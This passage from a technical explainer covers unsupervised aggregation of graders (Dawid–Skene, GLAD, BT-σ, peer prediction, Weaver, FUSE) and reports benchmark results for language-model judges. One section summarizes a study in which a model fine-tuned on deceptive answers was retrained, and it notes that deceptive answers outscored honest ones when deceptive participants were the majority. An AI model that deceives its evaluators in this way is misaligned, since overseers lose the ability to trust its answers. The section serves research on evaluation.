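| 6 | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The starting probabilities add up to 3, so we expect 3 correct and 3 incorrect answers, and the estimated class balance is 50%. A accepts answers 1 and 2, which count as 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 correct answers, so A's sensitivity is 1.67 / 3 = 0.56. The same two answers also count as 0.33 incorrect answers, so A's specificity is 1 − 0.33 / 3 = 0.89. Each later round repeats this count with the latest probabilities.

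| Grader | Round 1: sensitivity | specificity | Round 2: sensitivity | specificity | Final: sensitivity | specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Bayes' rule turns these rates into new probabilities. In round 1, a yes from A multiplies the odds by 0.556 / 0.111 = 5, and a no multiplies them by 0.444 / 0.889 = 0.5. The factors for yes and no are 2 and 0.2 for B, and 2 and 0.5 for C. For answer 2, the odds are 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5, which is a probability of 5/6, or 0.83. For answer 6, they are 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, so the probability stays at 0.67.

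Further rounds of EM lower C's estimated accuracy to chance. C accepts one of the two answers that A and B both accept, one of the two that they both reject, and one of the two on which they disagree, so C's votes don't help predict theirs. In a majority vote, C's vote would break the tie on the last two, accepting answer 6 and rejecting answer 3, while EM leaves both at 50%.

The result also depends on the starting guess. If we start from A's votes instead, EM estimates that A is perfect and that answers 3 and 6 are both incorrect. If we start from B's votes, it estimates that B is perfect and that both answers are correct. The estimated class balance is 50%, 33% or 67%, depending on the start. All three solutions give each row of votes a probability of 1/6, which is its share of the data, so no other solution can fit better. Because C is at chance, only A and B are useful, and two graders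 are not enough to determine the error rates. The moment formula would give zero divided by zero here, which makes the problem obvious, but EM returns plausible numbers without warning. Running EM from several starts is a quick way to check for this problem.

### Choosing a starting point

Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way of obtaining the estimates. It is sure in that no round makes the fit worse. But it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the estimates improves the fit, even though a very different set of estimates fits better.

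EM tends to find the mirror-image solution, with the two categories swapped, if most of the starting labels are wrong, so starting from the majority vote is safe only if the majority is usually right. With more than two categories, any relabeling of the categories fits equally well, so a five-category task has 120 equivalent solutions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, start EM from a moment estimate instead of a majority vote. They split the graders into three groups, average the votes within each group, and solve the moment equations as if each group were a single grader. They then estimate each grader's confusion matrix from how that grader's votes vary with another group's average, and start EM from these matrices. To match the solution to the right labels, they need each group, on average, to choose the correct label more often than any particular wrong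 one, though individual graders can do worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough graders and answers, one round of EM from this start reaches close to the best accuracy any method can achieve.

In their experiments, the better start made little difference to the final verdicts. On five crowdsourced data sets, the error rates from the two starts differed by no more than about one percentage point. When graders judged the relevance of web pages, for example, EM's error rate was 15.9% from the moment start and 15.7% from majority votes, compared with 26.9% for majority voting alone. On simulated data, EM reached the answer in fewer rounds from the moment start. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes the majority start as more common and requiring less computation. But Zhang and colleagues' data sets had between 39 and 762 graders.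 A user with three or four judges is closer to the six-answer example, where the start decided the result.

### Priors

A prior adds imaginary observations to the counts. Suppose a grader has seen only three correct answers and accepted them all. Maximum likelihood puts the grader's sensitivity at 100%, so a single rejection from this grader would prove that an answer is wrong. Adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection lowers the estimate to 4/5, or 80%. The prior matters in EM because an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% can become permanent. If we had started the six-answer example from strict majority verdicts, A's specificity would have been 100% in the first round, and no later round could have lowered it.

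Priors help most when each grader has cast few votes, or when the user has good reason to think that most graders are better than chance. As votes accumulate, they usually outweigh the prior. But when many solutions fit the votes equally well, the result depends on the prior no matter how many votes there are.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to two language-model classifiers, using 400 human labels to set the starting values and a prior that favored correct votes over errors. With only two graders, the estimates must depend heavily on the labels and the prior. In such cases it is safer to keep the known verdicts fixed in every round, as Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues suggest in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, than to use them only at the start.

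### Answers of unequal difficulty

Dawid–Skene gives a grader the same error rates on every answer with the same true verdict. Whitehill and colleagues' model, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item:

log-odds that grader i is right on item j = α_i × β_j.

Here α is the grader's ability and β is positive and larger for easier items. A grader with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β = 2, 88% when β = 1, and 62% when β = 0.25.

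Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half easy and half hard, with 50 labelers. All labelers were right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and weak ones 54%. The error rate was 4.5% for GLAD, 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to weak labelers as 25 to 1, but this is probably reversed. A majority vote with 48 good labelers would almost never be wrong, while one with two good labelers and 48 weak ones would be wrong on roughly 10% of the images, close to the 11.2% reported.

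Dawid–Skene did badly because it weighted labelers by their accuracy over all the images. Good labelers are 97.5% accurate overall and weak ones 77%, so their log-odds weights are 3.66 and 1.21, and one good vote counts as much as three weak ones. On the hard images, where the weights matter, the right values are 2.94 and 0.16, so one good vote should count as much as 18 weak ones.

On 160 photographs of smiles, which online workers sorted into genuine and social ones, GLAD agreed with expert labels 78.1% of the time, against 71.9% for majority voting. Its results were stable over 50 random starts, but these all began with the assumption that every labeler was better than chance, so they did not test for the mirror-image solution.

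The model has two drawbacks for small panels of graders. It must estimate a separate difficulty for each item, often from only a few votes. Difficulty can also lower a competent grader's accuracy toward 50% but not below it, so the model cannot represent a trick question that most of the panel gets wrong.

### Likelihood or moments

Likelihood methods handle **missing votes** easily. A grader who did not vote on an answer contributes no factor to Bayes' rule, although this is safe only if the reason for the missing vote is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that one well-known spectral method requires every grader to judge every item. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 graders who each judged about a fifth of 1,000 items. EM had an error rate of 7.6%, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for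 two spectral methods and 18.9% for majority voting. Part of EM's advantage probably comes from the model, since the spectral methods gave each grader a single accuracy and the simulated graders had asymmetric errors.

A confusion matrix for K categories has K(K − 1) free parameters, so a judge who rates answers from 1 to 5 has 20 error rates, compared with two when there are only two categories. Moment methods are also less reliable here, because third-order moments take many votes to estimate accurately. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that use only pairs of graders, and a simpler model that gives each grader one accuracy and spreads errors evenly over the wrong categories.

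**Small samples.** *AGORA* compares Dawid–Skene with a plain mean of the judges' ratings on 100 random panels of five language models. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with human ratings of summaries (SummEval), dialogue (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22).

| Data set | Items | Mean, 50 items | Dawid–Skene, 50 items | Mean, all items | Dawid–Skene, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
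| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.561 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.717 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.434 | 0.438 |

Dawid–Skene is worse than the mean on all three with 50 items and better on all three with the full sets. *AGORA*'s model needs fewer items because it treats the ratings as ordered. It gives each judge one reliability and a set of thresholds between neighboring ratings, so it estimates K numbers per judge instead of K(K − 1). With 50 items, its correlations are 0.545, 0.728 and 0.450. For yes-or-no votes, K and K(K − 1) are both 2, so this advantage disappears.

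More data does not help if the model is wrong. *AGORA* proves that when quality is continuous, Dawid–Skene, which sorts answers into a few classes, can stay below the best possible accuracy however many items it is fitted to. Shared errors are a bigger worry. EM attributes all agreement between judges to a single hidden verdict, so if several judges share a bias, the verdict it estimates may reflect that bias rather than the correct answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues fit a likelihood model that allows for dependence between judges. One pair of judges with a shared bias is enough to distort moment estimates too.

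### Judges who compare answers

Many judges do not accept or reject an answer but say which of two is better. The standard model for such data, Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a score s and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the scores. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, add one number per judge, σ_k, and call the result BT-σ:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k)).

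A small σ means that a judge responds sharply to differences in quality. If two answers are one point apart, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better one with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 does so with probability 0.62. Maximizing the likelihood of all the comparisons gives the scores and the σ's together. Qian and colleagues use the probabilities that the judges assign to each preference, and average over both orders of presentation to remove any bias toward the first or second answer.

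*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the same model with γ = 1/σ and states when the data determine the model's parameters. The answers must not all be equally good, because a judge's sharpness doesn't affect choices between equally good answers. The scale must also be fixed, since doubling every score and every σ leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Because γ must be positive, the model can't represent a judge who systematically prefers the worse answer.

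Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ with eight small language models. The table gives the correlation between each method's ranking and the human ranking, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four aspects of quality.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal judges | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.8 |

Most of the improvement over simple averaging comes from the ranking model, and weighting the judges adds only 1.1 and 1.3 points. On SummEval, the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored 50.4 with plain Bradley–Terry, so adding seven more judges and a set of weights gained almost nothing. The advantage of BT-σ is that the user doesn't need labels to find the best judge. The effects were also small in *AGORA*'s tests of the same idea, where giving each judge its own reliability raised the correlation by 0.001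 to 0.015 in five of six comparisons and lowered it by 0.010 in the sixth.

The estimated σ's measure consistency better than correctness. On SummEval, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge produced cycles (preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X), but only 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with people. A judge who always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently share such a preference, the final ranking may reflect it.

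### Open answers

Two essays or proofs rarely match word for word, so there may be no votes to count. Peer prediction, a method from economics, scores a report by how much it helps to predict other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer (the target) is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source earns

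log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 2% to 8%, the source scores log 4 ≈ 1.39. An empty answer scores about zero, and a misleading one can score below zero. Every participant takes each role in turn, and the expert never has to decide which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. The proof assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem gives an approximate version of the result without this assumption, for large, diverse pools of models. Neither theorem covers participants who collude. "Honest" means only that a model reports what it believes, so a misconception that all the models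 share gets a good score.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, and it worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, three of the four models that supplied answers were honest. In another test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive, though a much smaller expert was more resistant to deception.

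The scores are much less useful for grading individual answers. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That explains only part of the shortfall, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8. It also can't explain a negative value. Averaged over whole subjects, the correlation was 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

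Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a method that doesn't need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. They ask a language model whether two answers respond to the same source, such as the same document to summarize. The score is the model's Youden index on this task. When they altered the answers to mislead the evaluator, the method still separated faithful answers from problematic ones with an area under the curve of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. But the score can also rise because two answers share unhelpful material.

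Peer prediction also works for yes-or-no graders. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits the questions into two halves and, for each half, tabulates how often each pair of graders gives each combination of votes. It multiplies the determinants of each pair's two tables, and a grader's reward is the sum of these products over the other graders. The determinant of a two-by-two table of frequencies is the covariance that the moment estimators use, so under conditional independence a grader who adds random errors gets a smaller reward. A grader who reverses every vote changes the sign of both determinants and so gets the same reward as an honest one.

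## Applying the method to language-model judges and reward models

The estimators described so far start from a table of yes-or-no votes, which language-model graders rarely produce. One reward model outputs scores like 3.7 or −12, another outputs probabilities, and a judge may give marks from 0 to 5. Some graders accept almost everything. Two complete procedures deal with these problems. Weaver, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses labels for about 1% of the questions, while FUSE, by Lee and colleagues, uses none.

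Both procedures are used for best-of-N selection, in which a language model, the generator, writes N answers to a question and a program returns the one that the graders score highest. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, which is also the accuracy of picking an answer at random. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct, which is the highest accuracy that selection can reach. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and 100 answers per question, Pass@1 is 42.9% and Pass@100 is 81.0%, so a perfect grader would almost double the accuracy of random picking.

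A grader can be accurate overall and still be useless for selecting among answers to the same question. Suppose that half the answers are to easy questions and half are to hard ones, and that 90% of the answers to the easy questions are correct but only 10% of those to the hard ones. A grader that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, but it gives all the answers to a question the same verdict. The class balance matters less for selection than for grading, because its constant in Bayes' rule is the same for all the answers to a question and so can't change which one ranks first.

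### How much weights could gain

Before estimating any weights without labels, Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how much good weights could help. They fitted weights to the labels of all the answers and compared the result with an unweighted ensemble. The weights gained up to 11.2 points, and 7.8 on average. Keeping only the best few graders and counting them equally gained 3.6. The gains come from large differences between the graders' success rates, up to 37.5 points according to the paper's text and 40.7 according to one of its tables. These gains are upper limits because the weights were fitted and tested on the same answers.

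A few labels are not enough to learn such weights directly. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by 20.1 points on average. With these labels, naive Bayes scored 60.2% and logistic regression 72.1% on MMLU Pro, a broad exam that is harder than the original MMLU. Picking an answer at random scores 69.9%.

When correct labels are missing, agreement between graders gives some indication of whether their choice is right. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report in *Weaver* that on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the graders' collective choice was right 91% of the time when at least 20 of them agreed and 48% when they were evenly split. Individual graders were right 43% to 62% of the time. Each was choosing among 100 answers, so the chance level is Pass@1, about 43%. The weakest graders were therefore at chance and the best were nearly 20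 points above it, although *Weaver* describes the individual graders as barely better than a coin toss.

Asking one grader several times works less well than combining several graders. On GPQA, the best reward model picked a correct answer 58.4% of the time with one prompt and 55.3% with five prompts. The five most accurate reward models together reached 64.1%.

### Weaver: turning scores into votes

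Weaver first rescales each grader's scores to run from 0 to 1. The same score can still mean different things from different graders, because one reward model may score most answers above 0.8 and another hardly any. Weaver therefore picks a threshold and counts every score above it as a yes.

Weaver's success rate depends heavily on the choice of threshold. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it averaged 79.0% over four benchmarks. Tuning the thresholds on labels for 1% of the questions raised the average to 84.5%, and using labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. More labels made no further difference. However, another table in the same appendix lists 87.5% with labels for only 1% of the questions, so it's unclear how many labels are needed to tune the thresholds.

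Turning scores into votes also discards information. A logistic regression that used the original scores was 2.9 to 6.4 points better than one that used votes. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues find that votes are more reliable when labels are scarce, and Weaver's equations require votes.

The next step removes graders that nearly always vote the same way. They add little information, and they make the equations for the others harder to solve. But a grader that says yes 95% of the time may be an excellent one if 95% of the answers are correct, so the rule depends on the class balance:

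- If 20% to 80% of answers are correct, Weaver drops graders that say yes less than 20% or more than 80% of the time.
- If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops only those that say yes more than 80% of the time.
- If more than 80% are correct, it drops only those that say yes less than 20% of the time.

The table shows Weaver's success rate, in percent, with the 70B generator and different filters. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and MMLU College consists of college-level exam questions in science, mathematics and medicine.

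| Graders dropped | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 52.0 | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Those that mostly say no | 93.4 | 60.6 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| Those that mostly say yes | 83.4 | 69.7 | 87.9 | 78.4 |
| Both | 90.8 | 72.7 | 92.4 | 85.0 |

On GPQA Diamond, filtering adds 20.7 points, more than any gain from weighting in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison with full labels. But the wrong filter can lower the score. On MATH500, where 78% of the answers are correct, dropping the graders that approve most answers lowers it by seven points.

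The published rule would drop both kinds of grader on MATH500 and MMLU Pro, which gives 90.8% and 85.0% in this table. Weaver's main results on those benchmarks are 93.4% and 90.2%, much closer to the results from dropping only the graders that mostly output "no". The two experiments may differ in other settings, but a user who follows the rule as written may not get the higher figures.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had also used labels to screen the panel, leaving out reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets. Lee and colleagues later tested FUSE on the same graders, so although FUSE needed no labels of its own in those experiments, it benefited from this selection.

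### Weaver: fitting the error rates

Weaver takes the class balance, c, from the labelled 1%. This leaves two unknowns per grader, the sensitivity s and the specificity t, and two kinds of equation to find them:

share of answers that i accepts = c × s_i + (1 − c) × (1 − t_i)

share that i and j both accept = c × s_i × s_j + (1 − c) × (1 − t_i) × (1 − t_j).

The first equation always holds, but the second requires conditional independence. For the invented graders A and B, the equations give 0.36 + 0.12 = 48% for A alone and 0.288 + 0.048 = 33.6% for both. Both results match their table of votes.

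With 33 graders there are 33 equations of the first kind and 528 of the second, for 66 unknowns. Real votes never satisfy all the equations, so Weaver starts from a guess at the unknowns and adjusts it step by step to reduce the squared differences between the two sides of each equation. Bayes' rule then gives each answer's probability of being correct, and Weaver returns the answer with the highest probability. Because the class balance comes from labels, Weaver doesn't need third-order moments.

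However, the labels give only a rough estimate of the class balance. On MATH500, 1% of the questions is five questions, with 500 answers in total. These are much less informative than 500 answers to different questions, because the 8B generator gets some problems right almost every time and others almost never. Given the spread of its success rates across questions, a class balance estimated from five questions has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about two for 500 answers to different questions.

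Running 33 graders on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities from the question and the answer alone. When trained on 80% of the questions, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on the rest, but with only 5% it scored 42.6% on GPQA Diamond, no better than picking at random. The full panel still has to grade all the training questions, so the small model reduces total computation only if many similar questions follow. The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in computation, but its figures of 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs per question imply about 97%.

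### Pooling questions or fitting each one separately

Weaver pools the answers to all the questions in a benchmark and gives each grader one sensitivity and one specificity. Pooling provides plenty of data (50,000 answers for MATH500), but it can create dependence between graders that are independent on each question. Suppose two such graders each accept 95% of correct answers to easy questions and 60% of correct answers to hard ones, and half of the correct answers are to easy questions. Each grader then accepts 77.5% of all correct answers. If the graders were independent over the whole pool, they would jointly accept 60.1%. They actually jointly accept 63.1%, because both do worse on the hard questions.

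Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by sorting the questions into groups by difficulty and fitting Weaver separately to each. With the 70B generator, splitting the questions into five groups lowered the average success rate from 85.8% to 79.3%. With the 8B generator, a search over groupings and thresholds raised the rate from 70.0% to 74.8%, and to 77.0% when each reward model had its own threshold. An ordinary user could not get these gains, because the experiment measured difficulty as the share of correct answers, which requires a label for every answer.

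A possible substitute is the number of different final answers the generator gives to a question. On MATH500, this number had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the share of correct answers for the 8B generator and −0.84 for the 70B one. On GPQA, the correlations were only −0.12 and −0.09, perhaps because its multiple-choice questions allow few different answers.

FUSE avoids the problem when it fits each question separately. A grader that only recognizes easy questions gives the same vote to every answer to a question, so its votes on that question have no covariance with other graders' votes. The method therefore rates the grader as uninformative, which is correct when the goal is to select the best answer to each question.

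The disadvantage is that each question has only 50 or 100 answers, and often nearly all of them are right or nearly all wrong. For 37% of the GPQA questions, less than a tenth of the 70B generator's answers were correct. That leaves fewer than ten correct answers per question from which to estimate every grader's sensitivity. If 5% of the answers are correct, the covariances are also about a fifth as large as with balanced classes, so sampling error matters more. And if the same trick in a question misleads most graders, a method that uses only that question's data can't detect that the dissenting graders are usually right.

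Lee and colleagues compared the approaches on a mixed set of 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In one version, Weaver had labels for five questions from each benchmark. In the other, all of its labeled questions came from GPQA.

| Generator and labels | Unweighted | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, all benchmarks | 63.0 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| 8B, GPQA only | 64.2 | 58.4 | 65.2 |
| 70B, all benchmarks | 79.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
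| 70B, GPQA only | 80.8 | 79.6 | 82.4 |

Weaver did worse than equal weights in all four rows. One set of error rates does not suit five different exams, and using labels from only one exam worsened the results with the 8B generator. FUSE beat equal weights every time, but only by 1.0 to 2.4 points. The unweighted ensemble also partly adapts to each question, because Lee and colleagues rescale each grader's scores within the question before averaging them.

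### FUSE: a measure of dependence without labels

FUSE also turns scores into votes, but it chooses the thresholds without labels. It searches for thresholds that make the votes behave as if the graders were conditionally independent. This requires a measure of dependence that can be computed from the votes alone.

The measure follows from the moment equations of Jaffe and colleagues, where b is the class imbalance and J a grader's Youden index. Under conditional independence, the covariance of i and j is (1 − b²) × J_i × J_j, and the third-order moment, or third-order covariance, of i, j and k is −2b(1 − b²) × J_i × J_j × J_k. Dividing the second by the first cancels almost everything:

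third-order covariance of i, j and k / covariance of i and j = −2b × J_k.

The right-hand side depends on grader k but not on i or j, so if the graders are independent, the ratio for a given k is the same for every pair i and j. FUSE computes the variance of these ratios for each k and sums the variances. The total is zero under independence, so a total clearly above zero, after allowing for sampling error, means that some graders are dependent. A total of zero does not prove independence, because some kinds of dependence also give zero.

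Take the invented graders A, B and C, with Youden indices of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 and a class balance of 40%, and add a fourth grader, D, with an index of 0.6. For C, the ratio should be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 with every pair:

| Pair | Third-order covariance with C | Covariance of the pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0538 | 0.2688 | 0.20 |
| A and D | 0.0806 | 0.4032 | 0.20 |
| B and D | 0.0461 | 0.2304 | 0.20 |

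Now suppose that A and B share some errors, which adds 0.0672 to the covariance of their votes both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Their overall covariance rises to 0.3360. The third-order covariance with C doesn't change, because the two additions cancel. The ratio for A and B falls to 0.16 while the other two stay at 0.20, so the variance of the three ratios is no longer zero.

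The measure needs at least four graders, because with three there is only one pair for each k and nothing to compare it with. It also needs a lot of data. With 100 answers, each ratio in the example has a standard error of roughly 0.3, which is too large to detect a drop from 0.20 to 0.16. A panel of 33 graders has 5,456 groups of three, so dependence that affects many groups may still show up, but much of the variance measured on a single question must be noise.

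Choosing thresholds with this measure can also make the votes worthless. If every threshold is so high that no grader ever votes yes, all the covariances are zero and the measure shows no dependence. Lee and colleagues let the user decide which thresholds the search may consider, and implementations should exclude extreme ones. FUSE then searches by changing one grader's threshold at a time.

### FUSE: from groups of three to a final choice

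With the thresholds set, FUSE applies the estimator of Jaffe and colleagues to the votes and drops any grader whose estimated balanced accuracy is below one half. For every group of three graders, it computes the probability that an answer is correct from those three votes alone, then averages over all the groups. It does this instead of putting the remaining graders' error rates into the usual Bayes rule, which would require the whole panel to be conditionally independent.

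Averaging over groups of three keeps a large panel from producing extreme confidence. If 33 graders with 70% accuracy all accept an answer and the classes are balanced, Bayes' rule applied to all 33 votes gives odds of more than a trillion to one. Each group of three, and therefore the average, gives odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The average would badly understate the evidence if the graders were independent, but it is probably closer to the truth for graders that often repeat each other's mistakes.

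These averages serve as provisional labels. FUSE fits a logistic regression, which combines the graders' original scores into one probability, by looking for the weights that maximize

sum over answers of (2 × provisional probability − 1) × predicted verdict,

where the predicted verdict is +1 or −1. An answer with a provisional probability of 0.95 counts for 0.9 in this sum, and one at 0.5 counts for nothing. The answer to which the fitted regression gives the highest probability wins. Going back to the original scores recovers some of the detail that the thresholds removed, so FUSE can separate two answers that received identical votes. Lee and colleagues mention that one could simply choose the answer with the highest provisional probability, but they expect the regression to smooth out some of the noise.

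### The two methods compared

Lee and colleagues ran both methods on Saad-Falcon and colleagues' data, with 100 answers per question from each generator. All the graders, including large language-model judges, were available for the 70B generator's answers, but only small reward models were available for the 8B generator's. Weaver and an ordinary logistic regression used labels for 5% of the questions, which on MATH500 means 2,500 labelled answers. The table gives success rates in percent.

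| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Unweighted | FUSE | Weaver | Logistic, 5% labels | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70B generator** | | | | | | |
| GPQA | 42.9 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 96.2 | 98.6 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
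| **8B generator** | | | | | | |
| GPQA | 28.3 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 47.1 | 35.9 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.3 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 46.5 | 34.3 | 95.0 |
| MATH500 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| MMLU College | 64.1 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 98.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 46.6 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 96.8 |

FUSE beats equal weights in all ten rows, by 4.1 points on average. Weaver gains 4.0 points on average, but its results vary more. It gains nothing on MMLU Pro with the 8B generator and loses 0.4 points on MATH500. Each method beats the other in five rows. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 64.4% against 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, which is less than one question.

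The labelled regression, which uses 5% of the labels, is the best of the four methods on MATH500 with both generators. But with the 8B generator, it does worse than equal weights on the other four benchmarks.

Simpler methods without labels did much worse on the same data. Lee and colleagues found that the original estimator of Jaffe and colleagues did worse than equal weights in 7 of the 10 settings. They also tried Dawid–Skene, a mixture of normal distributions, and a later method of Jaffe and colleagues that allows for some dependence, and these three did worse than equal weights in 29 of 30 comparisons. On MATH500 with the 8B generator, Dawid–Skene scored 55.1%, about 20 points below the unweighted ensemble. FUSE changes the thresholds, the way votes are combined and the final scoring rule at once, so its advantage over the original estimator can't be attributed to the dependence measure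 alone.

Weaver's own paper reports a larger gain. With the 70B generator, Weaver averages 87.7% and an unweighted ensemble averages 69.1%, a difference of 18.6 points. But that ensemble contained only ten reward models, chosen by their rank on a public leaderboard. In Lee and colleagues' figures for GPQA, MATH500, MMLU College and MMLU Pro, Weaver averages 86.2% and equal weighting of the whole panel averages 83.0%, a difference of about 3 points.

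Most of the drop in Weaver's own average comes from its GPQA score. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but their baseline figures there match Lee and colleagues' figures for the full GPQA set. When Lee and colleagues reran the published code on the full set, Weaver scored 66.4%. The rerun also gave 74.8% on MATH500 with the 8B generator, compared with 80.0% in the paper. Lee and colleagues attribute such differences to typos in the original tables. With the lower GPQA figure, Weaver's average falls just below the 86.7% of o3-mini, the OpenAI reasoning model it had narrowly beaten in the paper.

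Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on two sets of harder questions, using 50 answers per question. One set was 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. The other was 123 modified problems from the shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| Method | Humanity's Last Exam | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 52.1 | 53.3 |
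| Unweighted | 51.4 | 63.8 |
| Best single grader | 53.5 | 59.7 |
| Logistic, 5% labels | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Weaver | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| FUSE | 54.3 | 63.8 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, equal weights and Weaver did slightly worse than picking an answer at random (Pass@1). FUSE did best, but it beat Pass@1 by only 2.2 points. Lee and colleagues kept only questions with at least one correct candidate answer, so a perfect grader would have scored 100%. FUSE closed less than a twentieth of the gap between Pass@1 and that score. Better weights don't help much when the graders barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

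On the IMO problems, the nine graders were about equally accurate and their errors were only weakly correlated, so equal weights were close to the best possible. FUSE scored exactly the same as equal weights, while Weaver scored 1.7 points lower and the labelled regression 3.6 points lower. With 123 problems in the set, Weaver's loss amounts to about two problems.

The models in all these experiments are now dated. The two Llama generators are from 2024, as are many of the graders in the main comparison. The test on Humanity's Last Exam used stronger models, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview generating the answers and GPT-5.2 among the graders, but newer generations have replaced these too. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current panel would achieve. The comparisons between combination rules should stay valid for longer, though they depend on how much the graders in a panel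 differ.

### Layouts, and graders that abstain

Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, apply Weaver to a very different task, checking generated layouts. A user describes a room or a poster, for example a bedroom with identical nightstands placed symmetrically, and a language model generates layouts, which may not fit the description. The user labels about ten of them. GPT-5.4 then writes 50 short programs that check layouts by measuring distances, angles and overlaps. Each program returns yes or no, or abstains if it can't get the information it needs.

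The test covered 26 descriptions, with 100 layouts for each. The table shows each method's average F1 score.

| Method | Rooms | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Best single program | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Weaver | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Weaver was best or tied for best on 18 of the 26 descriptions. Majority voting failed when most of the programs were too strict. On one poster it scored 0.06, while the program that had done best on the ten labelled examples scored 0.95.

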